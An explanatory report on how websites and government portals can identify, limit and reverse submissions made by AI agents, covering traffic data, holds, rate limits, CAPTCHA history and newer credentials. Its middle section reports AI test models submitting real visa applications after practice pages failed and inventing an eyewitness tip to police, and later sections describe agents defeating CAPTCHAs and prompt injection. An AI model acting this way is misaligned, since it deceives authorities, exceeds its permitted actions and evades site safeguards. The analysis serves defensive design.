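# How Websites and Government Portals Can Handle Submissions Made by AI Agents

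## What a website can do when an AI agent submits something

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions with some autonomy, such as opening web pages and filling in and sending forms. People use agents to compare prices, order goods and book appointments, and in 2026 Anthropic's Claude models filed visa applications. Companies and governments designed nearly all the websites agents use with human users in mind. They based the length of a form and the number of staff who process it on assumptions about how fast a person types and how many forms a person will bother to send.

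*The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), by HUMAN Security, a firm that sells protection against bots, separates agents from two other kinds of AI traffic: crawlers, which collect pages in bulk to train models, and scrapers, which fetch particular pages so that a chatbot can answer a question. Crawlers and scrapers only read pages, while agents also send things to a receiving system, meaning the website, government portal, marketplace or programming interface that takes them in. An agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and is run by an agent operator, which is a company or person, for instance OpenAI or Meta.

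An agent-made submission is a form, order, comment, report or application that the agent itself sends. If a chatbot writes a complaint and a person reads it, pastes it into the council's web form and submits it, the submission is the person's own, even though AI drafted the complaint. The distinction is less clear in practice, because many agents stop at a login page, a card number or a final confirmation and give control back to the person. Rijo (2026), in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, reports that Microsoft cannot separate the agent's part of such a visit from the person's, although its analytics tool, Clarity, records visits on a very large number of sites. An order is clearly agent-made when, as in an example from Microsoft Clarity's *The Next 5 Years of Clarity*, a person gives the instruction and an AI fills in the checkout form and completes the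 order.

### How much traffic comes from agents

AI agents are still a very small part of web traffic. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) counted 9.8 million website visitors over the 30 days to 28 November 2026 and found that 0.2% were AI agents. Bots made up 44% of the visitors, and excluding them raises the agents' share to 0.35%. The count includes assistants such as Meta's Muse, which use a real browser that can run JavaScript and can act on a site for a person. It excludes chatbots that fetch a page's text without such a browser.

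Packer's sample is small and far from random. It consists of a few dozen customers of a detection service he sells, and sites mostly buy such a service because they have trouble with bots. But a much larger count supports the same conclusion. Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) reports 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human sessions on 28 November, the busiest day of the holiday weekend. Agents made up less than 0.1% of sessions, even though the count covered the 979 shopping sites where Microsoft found the most agent traffic. Both counts miss any agent that the detection software classifies as human.

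Some published figures are far higher. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is automated, but this includes crawlers and scrapers of every sort. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for how websites could state their terms to bots, cites two of the best-known figures for automated traffic. The security firm Imperva put it above 53% of all requests in 2025, and Cloudflare put it at 57.5% of page requests in June 2026. The two figures measure different things, and neither counts agents separately.

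Growth rates should be read with the same care. HUMAN Security recorded a 7,851% rise in agent traffic in a year, but from a base close to zero, and in December 2025 agents still produced only 1.7% of traffic from AI systems. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the bot-protection firm DataDome measured a 41.5% rise in the third quarter of 2026 and found Muse on sensitive online forms. A single company can move these numbers. Over the Black Friday weekend, Meta paid Muse users $25 after their first $100 purchase, and Microsoft Clarity recorded Meta's daily sessions at 53% above the average of the previous nine days.

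It is harder to measure how often an agent's visit ends in a submission. In Microsoft's data for August and September 2026, a checkout step appeared in 25% of agent sessions and 15% of human ones. In its November data, 10,251 of about 5.1 million agent sessions, or 0.2%, included a purchase. The two studies cover different sites and months, and part of the gap between 25% and 0.2% probably comes from how the data was measured. As Rijo explains, Clarity infers steps such as checkout from the text on buttons, and the 25% appears to be based on fewer than a quarter of the sessions in the study. The purchase figure is closer to a count of submissions, but it leaves out every form that is free to submit.

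### The path of one booking

A patient might ask an AI agent to book a dental check-up for Thursday afternoon. The agent plans the steps and fills in what she left out, such as which Thursday she means, how late the afternoon may run, and whether any dentist will do. Then it opens the clinic's booking page in a browser. *FP-Agent* (2026), a paper on how to recognise such agents, distinguishes agents that run in the cloud from those that run on the user's own machine, either as an extension to an ordinary browser or inside a browser built around an agent, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. A request from a cloud agent usually comes from a data centre's network address, while a request from an extension comes from the patient's home connection, perhaps with her login already in place, and looks very much like one she made herself.

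Each request also carries a user-agent string, a line of text in which the browser or bot identifies itself, but nothing verifies this text. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of the requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure.

When an AI agent books a clinic appointment for a patient, the clinic's software can check that every required field is filled in, the date exists, the slot is still free, and the account has not sent twenty other bookings in the past hour. These checks don't establish whether the agent chose the day the patient wanted, so a booking for the wrong Thursday can still pass.

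The software now writes the booking to its database, and 3:20 disappears from the calendar that other patients see. This is the commit, the moment when a submission first affects someone else. A man who would have taken 3:20 now has to pick another day or another clinic. Then a receptionist turns down a caller and the dentist plans her afternoon, and each step makes the booking harder to undo.

On many booking sites, the check, the database entry and the commit happen within about a second, but the clinic could separate these steps. It could act when the browser requests the page, when the form arrives, between the form's arrival and the commit, or after the commit.

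### Identify, limit, reverse

Identifying means finding out who or what is submitting, and for whom. The clinic can try to tell people from software with a CAPTCHA puzzle. It can check a cryptographic signature that only the holder of the agent operator's secret key could have produced. Or it can ask for a delegation credential, a signed statement that a named principal has authorised the agent to do stated things, such as book one appointment. From a valid OpenAI signature, the clinic would know whose agent it was dealing with, but not whether the patient had asked for a check-up. It could confirm her request with a delegation credential and still not know which Thursday she meant.

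A website can limit how many submissions it receives by using rate limits or friction. A rate limit caps the number of submissions one sender may make in a given time. Friction is any fee, step or delay that makes submitting harder or more expensive, such as a £20 deposit on each booking. Rate limits depend on identification, since a sender can evade a cap of two bookings by using a new name each time. Friction works without identification, but it affects every sender. A deposit may keep a poorer patient from booking, while a reseller of appointments may treat it as a business expense.

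Reversing a submission means canceling what the agent sent, and an undo window is a stated period in which someone can do that. An undo window before the commit is called a hold. During a hold, the clinic has the form, but canceling it affects no one. After the commit, the clinic can only take a compensating action, which is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets the original without erasing it. The clinic could put the 3:20 slot back on the calendar, but that would not help the man who has already gone elsewhere.

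Appointments also show why a true hold is not always possible. If the clinic reserves the 3:20 slot while it waits for the patient to confirm, other patients can't book it. If it leaves the slot open, someone else may take it before she confirms. A complaint to a regulator, however, can wait in a queue for a day because the delay affects other people very little.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the field in a similar way. It argues that society will need technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents to attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harmful actions. Shaping, as the paper uses the term, is much broader than limiting. Most of the paper's proposals also require many parties to agree on a standard, whereas a clinic can set a cap or a cancellation period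 by itself.

### Four problems that call for different measures

Suppose the agent books a clinic appointment for this Thursday when the patient meant next Thursday. She needs a message that states the date plainly enough for her to notice the mistake, and a chance to cancel. The clinic would gain little by identifying her or the agent's operator, since both are honest, and a rate limit would not help because the agent made only one booking.

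An agent might also book an appointment when the patient only asked for the clinic's opening hours. The model may be at fault, or the agent may have followed instructions planted by a malicious website, an attack that *FP-Agent* mentions and calls prompt injection. A right to cancel still has some value here, but the patient has no reason to look for a booking she doesn't expect. If the confirmation goes to an inbox that the agent sorts for her, she may never learn of it. The clinic would do better to text a phone number it already had on file. A delegation credential could stop the booking earlier, since one that covers only questions about opening hours gives the clinic grounds to refuse.

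Some principals use agents to abuse the system. A reseller might send fifty agents to take every Thursday slot at the clinic, and the agents would be doing what he asked. A free undo window helps him, because he can book everything, sell what he can and cancel the rest. Caps work against him if the clinic can tell that the fifty bookings come from one source. It is hard to tell him from an ordinary customer by behaviour alone. HUMAN Security gives the example of an agent that browses products rapidly and completes a checkout, which may be somebody's shopping assistant or a fraud operation. Cloudflare, whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, notes that some bots are wanted and some humans are not. It argues that a site should care less about whether a visitor is human than about whether the visit is an attack or an unreasonable load.

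Demand can also swamp a clinic when nobody misbehaves. If booking takes ten seconds of a patient's attention instead of fifteen minutes on the telephone, more patients will book, and they have every right to. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) studies surges of this kind in the public sector and separates a rise in the number of requests from a rise in the complexity of each one. Agents may add applications by finding benefits for which their users qualify, and they may lengthen the average complaint letter by drafting text. A clerk who has to read the longer letters has the same work whether an agent made them or a person used AI to draft them. Rate limits are unlikely to ease the added complexity, according to the paper. They also do little about a high volume of legitimate requests. When a thousand people send one form each, a cap per sender catches none of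 them, and a cap on the total turns away people with a good claim. The remaining options are to add staff, simplify the forms or find a fairer way to share out the available services.

### What the receiver can see

An agent operator can help prevent bad bookings by training its model to ask before it sends anything, and the principal can insist on reading the form first. But an operator's precautions cover only its own agents, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model (one whose files the developer has published) and run an agent with no precautions. The clinic receives forms from all of them. A cap or hold in the clinic's system is the last safeguard before a booking affects somebody else, and it works the same way whether the form comes from a person or from any developer's agent.

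The clinic also has all the forms in one database, so it can notice fifty bookings with the same phone number, even if they came through several agent operators who each handled too few to notice.

A website's great weakness is that it receives little besides the form. The clinic doesn't receive the patient's instruction to her assistant, and any record of the model's reasoning stays with the agent operator. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same problem from the network's side, where servers deal with intermediaries that hide the user from them. The booking for the wrong Thursday, the appointment no one requested, the reseller's first booking and a correct booking can reach the clinic as identical forms.

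The agent operator may have the instruction and reasoning that the clinic lacks, but not know that 3:20 was the last free slot of the month or that the patient already has an appointment on Tuesday. Only the patient knows what she meant, and she may not have watched the agent at all, since she used it to save time. If the clinic wants to be sure about a booking, it has to ask her, and each question takes up some of the time she saved.

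## Claude's visa applications and police tip, 2026

In May 2026, an AI model that Anthropic was testing sent the US State Department an application for a non-immigrant visa, the kind that tourists, students and temporary workers need. It sent 19 more in August. On 18 July, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. No traveller wanted the visas, and no witness supplied the tip. These submissions resemble the clinic appointment that no patient requested, except that Anthropic was both the principal and the agent operator.

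Both cases became public on 9 October 2026, when Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorted its models' unintended actions into four groups, one of which is sensitive forms that Claude submitted to real websites when it should not have. Anthropic did not name the agencies, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The names came from the agencies themselves. A State Department official gave the number of visa applications to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, and the Philadelphia police issued a statement.

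### What Anthropic asked the models to do

The visa applications seem to have begun as a form-filling exercise. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that practice environments failed to load and that the model then sent incomplete applications to the real site. Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, also says that the model went to the real form when the practice form would not open, but does not name the agency. Both accounts may rest on Anthropic's word. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, a story for the Associated Press, adds that the model submitted the forms instead of stopping before submission, so the exercise was probably meant to end with a completed but unsent form.

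The State Department official described the sender only as one of Anthropic's testing models. For the cases involving forms, Park lists Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, and a research model that the company has not released and does not consider frontier. Haiku 4.5 sent the police tip, so the research model most likely sent the visa applications.

The tip arose separately from the failed practice pages. According to Anderson, Anthropic had asked Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about open homicides. The model filled in the tip form at about 11:30 p.m. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes it as writing, "I may have information regarding this case." Novaknown's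 *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes the text as a made-up eyewitness account.

According to the Novaknown article's headline, the model was also told not to submit anything destructive. If so, the wording left a lot to the model's judgement. A person would probably understand that lying to homicide detectives is destructive, but a model could take the word to cover only actions like deleting a file or cancelling an order, not sending a message through a public form. In Park's summary, Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of the failures if the test tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. The company adds that users give agents vague tasks every day, so better wording in the tests can't be the whole remedy.

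Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. The term fits the visa applications well but fits the tip poorly, because nothing was blocking Haiku 4.5. The model was free to choose its task, chose one that required a witness, and invented the witness. An operator might correct the behaviour in the visa applications by training a model to stop when a page fails, but that training would do little to keep a model from inventing a witness.

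### Why the tests ran on the live internet

AI companies measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Outside researchers wrote many of the ones Anthropic uses. Some benchmarks require the model to find obscure facts on the web. Park gives Anthropic's reasons for running those on the real internet: nobody can realistically imitate the whole web offline, other companies run the same tests live, and scores are comparable only if the conditions match.

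This argument is fair for search but weaker for forms. A copy of a visa application on a closed network tests nearly the same skill as the original, and the practice pages suggest that somebody had already considered using copies. The mistake was leaving the real site accessible when the copy failed.

Running the same task many times made a rare mistake more likely. A model does a task slightly differently each time, so Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times to get an average. If a model submits the form in one run out of a hundred, a thousand runs would produce about ten real submissions. A customer who uses an agent once has the same odds per attempt but would probably never see the problem.

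### How long it took to find out

Anthropic began reviewing its test records in July, after its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff first checked tests that should have had no internet access, then those that had been given access deliberately. Novaknown reports that they found the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku 4.5 sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and the State Department on 8 October. By then the department had held the application from May for more than four months.

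Neither the State Department nor the police had noticed anything. The State Department handles millions of visa applications a year, so 20 incomplete ones would not stand out. The police had no pattern to notice in a single tip, and found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives afterwards. Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity break-ins. On the known facts, Anthropic is right about the impact, though its own actions did little to keep it small.

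The company has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring work. It is also changing how it trains its models, and has extended the review to lower-risk tests, its own staff's use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. Switching off the internet protects government websites from Anthropic's tests, but not from the agents that customers run, which need internet access to be useful. For protection from those agents, the websites depend on the new training. In September 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, reported that it had found other agents misusing government websites.

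### The White House demand

The US government responded the day Anthropic published its report. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had created five days earlier under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It demanded that every AI company disclose immediately any incidents involving its models, repair any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and put safeguards in place. It also told Anthropic to offer to help the affected agencies and any Americans harmed.

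The demand at least nominally closed a gap in the administration's new AI framework. A month earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the framework gave companies no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. An unreleased research model filing visa applications is close to the kind of incident the framework did not cover.

The task force called notification "not optional", but as Curi and colleagues point out, it did not say in its statement how the government would enforce the duty or what penalty a company would face for ignoring it. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, but such memoranda usually create no legally enforceable duty.

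Even with penalties, the rule would have made a small difference in Philadelphia. No one at Anthropic knew what had happened until 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice had passed, so immediate disclosure would have shortened the delay by only nine days. A duty to read the logs within, say, a week of any test that touches the live internet would have shortened it far more, but the task force did not ask for one.

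### What happens to a visa form and to a tip

After submitting a visa form, the applicant normally has to pay a fee and attend an interview at an embassy or consulate before a consular officer decides. The form affects nobody until the applicant books an interview slot that somebody else could have used. In effect, the department holds every application until a person turns up with a passport. An agent with a payment card might be able to pay the fee, but it can't attend the interview.

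The official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of the 20 applications. The department may have set them aside as incomplete, so the case does not prove that the later steps stopped them, but those steps would have stopped complete applications too. They also help an honest applicant whose agent has entered the wrong date of birth, because they give her a reason to check the form again before the interview.

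This protection requires applicants to pay fees, take days off work and sometimes travel a long way. Governments impose it because they want to question travellers, not because they worry about software. A council could not ask as much of someone who wants a parking permit. A false application can also do some harm while it is pending. If it carried a real person's name, an officer might later compare it with that person's own application and ask why the two differ.

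After the sender submits a tip, the website stores it and emails the police. A detective who reads the email can start work without hearing from the sender again. A false tip can waste days of an investigator's time, throw suspicion on an innocent person, or raise the hopes of a victim's family. Deleting the tip would not undo much of this harm.

In Philadelphia, a spam filter apparently kept the tip from reaching a detective. Anderson reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and never forwarded, while Novaknown says that it entered police records and that the notification email went to spam. The filter stopped the tip more by luck than by design. A filter that catches a tip from an invented witness may also catch one from a real witness, who would have no way of knowing that nobody had read it.

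### Analysis: would the usual measures have changed the outcome?

The answers here are inferences from the reported facts, since neither agency has tried these measures on the same models.

A hold works in the visa case because the application isn't processed until the applicant takes another step. With many other holds, the submission takes effect unless somebody cancels it. If the tip site had held each tip for 24 hours and let the sender withdraw it, the tip would still have gone through, because Haiku 4.5 had finished its task and had no reason to come back, and nobody at Anthropic knew about it. The site could instead ask senders to confirm through an emailed link, which would stop an agent that has no mailbox but would also require witnesses to leave an address. Police staff could also screen tips during the 24 hours, but that takes time, and a fluent account of a real killing may well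 pass.

A cap would not have stopped the tip or the May application, because each was a single submission. It could have reduced the 19 submissions in August if they came close together and the department could recognise that they came from one sender. With a cap of five a day, the department would still have received at least the first five. A travel agency filing for a tour group would run into the same limit.

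A signature from the agent operator would have been more useful. The State Department could have refused every application signed by a company's test system, or asked Anthropic about the first one in May, three months before the other 19. This assumes Anthropic signs its test traffic and the department checks signatures.

A signature on the tip would mainly have helped afterwards, because the police could have used it to find out whom to call. They could not demand one from everybody. Tip lines commonly accept anonymous messages because witnesses may be afraid of the killer or the killer's friends, and some of them would not write to a site that identified every sender. As long as the site accepts unsigned tips, an agent that doesn't sign looks the same as an anonymous witness.

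A CAPTCHA is the most natural of these measures for a tip line because it would let the witness stay anonymous. It is hard to say whether one would have stopped either model. A model that takes a puzzle as a sign that the site wants only humans would give up, and Haiku 4.5, which could choose from random pages across the web, might have moved on to an easier one. The visa model, however, had already worked around one obstacle, the practice page that failed to load.

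## CAPTCHA and the attempt to test for a human

CAPTCHA is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", and websites usually put one in front of a sign-up page, a comment box or a checkout. A CAPTCHA on a clinic's booking form would once have kept out most automated bookings, but the clinic can't count on that in 2026. Even a perfect test would not distinguish a patient's AI assistant from a reseller's.

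### Distorted words

*CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, set out the theory behind these tests in 2003. At the time, programs were opening thousands of free email accounts a minute, and Yahoo had begun asking new users to type out a distorted word. The paper's reasoning comes from cryptography. A CAPTCHA is secure only as long as nobody has solved a stated AI problem, such as reading distorted letters, just as some ciphers are secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers quickly.

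Under the formal definition, at least a share α of the population must pass the test with a probability above β, and anyone with a program that passes with a probability above η must be able to use it to solve the AI problem behind the test. The paper calls this a win-win situation because websites can keep programs out while the problem remains unsolved, and a program that gets through represents an advance in AI. The paper does not promise a permanent barrier, since it acknowledges that many AI researchers already expected machines to solve all such problems eventually.

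By 2008 researchers had published programs that could read several widely used distorted-text CAPTCHAs, in some cases more than 90% of the time. That year *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, described a harder version that also used visitors' answers to transcribe scanned books and newspapers. It showed words from the scans that two text-recognition programs had failed to read. Each visitor typed an unknown word and a control word, whose answer the system already had. If the control word was right, the system counted the other answer as a vote on the unknown word. In one year visitors transcribed more than 440 million words, and their accuracy was 99.1% in a check against New York Times articles.

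reCAPTCHA's designers expected faded ink and scanner noise to defeat software for longer than computer-generated distortions would. At first, programs that could read ordinary CAPTCHAs failed on every scanned word. About six years later, *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014), an announcement from Google, which by then owned reCAPTCHA, reported that AI could solve even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy.

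### Image grids and hidden scores

Google's replacement, reCAPTCHA v2, began with a box that visitors ticked to say they were not robots. Software analysed their behaviour before, during and after the click, and visitors it flagged as possible bots had to pick out pictures of some object, such as cats in the first examples and buses or traffic lights later. The picture test relied on programs being unable to recognise everyday objects in photographs, which became less true as image recognition improved. A program solved about 71% of the picture tests in 2016, and *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported one that solved all of them.

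Plesner and his co-authors also compared their program with a person. The program had to solve 2.7 puzzles on average before Google let it through, and the person 3.5. They tested only one person, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the comparison shows little more than that Google did not treat the program worse. Browser history made a larger difference. A browser with no history faced 8.4 puzzles on average, while one with a real user's cookies and browsing history faced 2.7, so much of the test concerned the browser's past. A person who clears her cookies for privacy probably has to solve more puzzles.

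Google removed the visible test in reCAPTCHA v3. The service gives each visit a score from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human), and each website chooses the score it will accept. This approach assumes that a program lacks a convincing browsing history and doesn't move around a page as a person does. The assumption fails when an AI agent works inside its user's browser, which already holds the user's history and logins. Websites often give visitors with doubtful scores a picture test. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) calls this fallback the weakest link in the chain.

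### People against programs in 2023

The largest comparison of people and programs is by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. They inspected 200 popular websites to see which CAPTCHAs were in use, then paid 1,400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. In the main study, half the participants knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs, while the other half thought they were testing account sign-up forms. The researchers compared the participants' results with the best published results for programs on each type of CAPTCHA.

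| Test | People, time | People, accuracy | Programs, time | Programs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

Some of the human accuracy figures may not measure accuracy directly. The checkbox range matches the share of people to whom Google showed no pictures, so it probably doesn't count mistakes. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues had no answer key, so they measured how often people shown the same word agreed. Agreement rises from 65% to 85% overall if capitalization is ignored. People and programs also attempted different puzzles. But even with generous corrections, people didn't clearly do better than programs on any type of test in the table.

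### What AI agents solve in 2026

Most of those programs were specialised, each built for a particular test. A general AI agent meets a CAPTCHA in the middle of another task and has to work out what the puzzle requires, then click in the right places. This was still hard in 2025, when the best agents passed about 40% of the puzzles in a collection called Open CaptchaWorld, according to *CaptchaMind* (2026).

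By February 2026 that had changed. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 picked out the right animal every time, and that leading models passed a harder puzzle, in which the solver swaps tiles to complete a row, 80–90% of the time. In June, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten families of puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 90% across all ten families, and the weakest agent scored 9.4%. On distorted text, the five leading models scored at or close to 100%.

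Opus 4.6 fell to 62% on harder versions of five of the puzzle families. Its score fell more when Song and colleagues also checked whether the recorded clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle was meant to be solved. On the eight families where they could check this, Opus went from 88% to 24%, and the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. Checking behaviour seems to work better against agents than checking answers. Before relying on it, a website's operators would want to know how many people the check rejects, especially people who use a keyboard or a switch instead of a mouse.

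*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) tested people and AI models on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two people solved 94.1% of them. Three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%, and a small open-weight model that the team trained on such puzzles solved 71.7%, up from 11.4% before training. Much of that gain came from learning to press the submit button, which the untrained model usually failed to do, rather than from better image recognition. Also in September, Sivakorn and Gottlieb reported that free models running on an ordinary laptop passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions.

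These rates probably understate what the best agents can do now, because developers have since released stronger models. They are also far above what a website can tolerate, because a program can keep trying. Von Ahn and colleagues wrote in 2008 that a CAPTCHA counts as broken once a computer passes it 5% of the time, and by that standard all the established types are broken.

Designers can still invent puzzles that agents fail. Liu and colleagues built 27 new types that involve things like shadows, motion and dragging. People solved 98.8% of them, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9% and cost about $3,100 to run over the whole test. But the team had kept only types on which another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 30% in a pilot, which partly explains the low scores. Agents often failed by using the wrong action, such as pressing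 submit when they should have dragged a piece. That looks like the kind of fault that training fixed in CaptchaArena, and I do not expect the new puzzles to stay effective for as long as scanned words did.

The 2003 paper proposed repeating the test when the gap between people's and programs' success rates narrows. A program that passes one time in ten passes twice in a row only one time in a hundred. But repetition is practical only if the gap is still wide. At the September success rates of 94.1% for people and 71.7% for the trained model, and assuming each puzzle is independent, requiring ten correct answers in a row would let the model through 3.6% of the time (0.717¹⁰) and people only 54% of the time (0.941¹⁰). Allowing a few mistakes is fairer to people, but reducing both kinds of error to around 1% then takes about fifty puzzles. At 15 seconds each, these would take the patient more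 than twelve minutes before she could book a check-up.

### What the tests cost people

Von Ahn and colleagues estimated that people were typing more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day in 2008. At about 13 seconds each, that is some 360,000 hours of work a day. In the version that used scanned words, people's answers also helped turn scanned books into readable text.

Searles and colleagues found that people took 27% longer on average to solve the test when it was part of a sign-up form than when it was the only task, so laboratory timings are likely to be too short. Solving time also rose by 0.09 seconds per year of age, or about 4.5 seconds between ages 20 and 70. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, although they were being paid. The study involved ten tests, so a clinic with one test on its form should expect fewer people to give up. In *Dazed & Confused*,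 a 2023 study of reCAPTCHA v2 in real use, 40% of participants found the picture version annoying, compared with fewer than 10% for the checkbox.

Some people cannot pass a CAPTCHA at all, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards, has objected to the tests on these grounds since 2005. W3C's *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"* states that most CAPTCHAs block people who are blind, deaf or hard of hearing, or who have low vision or a cognitive disability such as dyslexia. W3C was still working on the problem in 2021, when it published *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, a draft note on alternatives to visual tests.

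Accessibility rules normally require a text description of every meaningful image, so that a blind person's screen reader can read it aloud. Describing a CAPTCHA image would give away the answer, so W3C's guidelines allow the text to explain only what the image is for, as long as the site also offers a test that uses another sense, usually hearing. Someone who is both deaf and blind can use neither the visual nor the audio test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their new puzzles could burden disabled users more than others, which seems likely because the puzzles depend on motion and precise dragging.

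The formal definition allows all these people to fall within 1 − α, the share of the population that need not be able to pass. If α is 0.95, a test that one person in twenty can never solve still qualifies. An online shop may decide to accept the lost sales, but an office that pays disability benefits doesn't have that choice. Its applicants are also among the people who would gain most from an AI agent that fills in forms.

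### Proof of work, device tokens and personhood credentials

Three newer measures don't use puzzles. One is proof of work, which slows visitors down slightly by making each browser do a computation. The website sends the browser a random string. The browser appends a number to the string and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random. It tries different numbers until the output begins with, say, 20 zeros in binary. Each try has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, so the browser needs about a million tries, while the website can check the answer with one. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1992 to combat junk email. In 2025 many open-source software projects adopted Anubis, a tool that uses proof of work to slow down AI crawlers.

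A correct answer proves only that a computer did the calculation, not that a person was present, so a patient's agent passes when its browser does the calculation. The computing time matters only at high volume. If each answer takes a second, a crawler that fetches ten million pages needs 116 days of computing, but a reseller who wants fifty clinic appointments needs less than a minute. A patient with an old phone may wait longer for her one booking than the reseller's server does for each of his.

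Device attestation relies on a company to vouch that a visitor is using a genuine device. Privacy Pass, a protocol that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in its current form in 2024, lets the device pass on that assurance without identifying its owner. Apple built a version into iPhones and Macs in 2022. When a website asks for a token, Apple checks the device, and another company, such as Cloudflare, signs the token without seeing it. In the RSA version, the device hides the token *m* by multiplying it by *r*ᵉ, where *r* is a random number and *e* is the signer's public key. The signer raises the result to its secret power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ*r*. The device then divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*. Because the signer never saw *m*, it cannot later connect the token on the website to the device that asked for it.

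The token proves that the device passed a check, not that a person was holding it. If the patient's agent runs on her own phone, in a browser that supports the tokens, it can use them just as she would. The same assistant running in a data centre has no phone to obtain tokens through, so the site may turn it away even though she gave it the same instruction. A reseller would need real devices, and whoever checks them can cap the number of tokens each one receives. These requirements raise his costs, but the device check also shuts out patients whose devices are too old or come from the wrong manufacturer.

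*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes something closer to what CAPTCHA was meant to provide. A government or another trusted body would check that an applicant is a real person and give her one credential. Unlike the digital identity that some public services require, the credential would let her prove to a website that she is a person without revealing who she is. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so a clinic could recognise her when she returned but could not link her to the pseudonym she used at a shop.

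This would make a cap on bookings much harder to evade, because each new name would need a separate person. However, the credential proves only that the issuer once checked a person. That person can give it to her agent, which Adler and colleagues consider a legitimate use because it shows a website that someone is behind the agent. She can also rent it to the reseller, and the clinic would receive the same proof in both cases.

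### Why a perfect human test would still fail

One example in the 2003 paper is a November 1999 poll in which the website Slashdot asked which graduate school was best in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. The harm came from repeated voting. A test for humans looked like the right solution because only a program could vote 20,000 times, and in 1999 hardly anyone had a good reason to use a program to vote once.

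AI agents give people that good reason. A blind patient may rely on an agent to book her check-up, and the clinic has no reason to refuse the booking. Meanwhile, the reseller can hire people to pass the test. Searles and colleagues describe CAPTCHA farms, sweatshop-like businesses where workers solve tests all day for other people's bots. A test for a human can't screen out these bots, because humans are solving it for them.

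A CAPTCHA may favour abusive agents over well-behaved ones. OpenAI trained Operator, an agent it released in January 2025, to hand CAPTCHAs back to the user. Someone running an abusive agent has no reason to add such a rule. A CAPTCHA on a clinic's website is therefore most likely to stop agents whose developers taught them to respect the site owner's wishes. A well-behaved agent cannot honestly pass a test for humans, but it could identify itself as an agent by signing its requests under a scheme such as Web Bot Auth.

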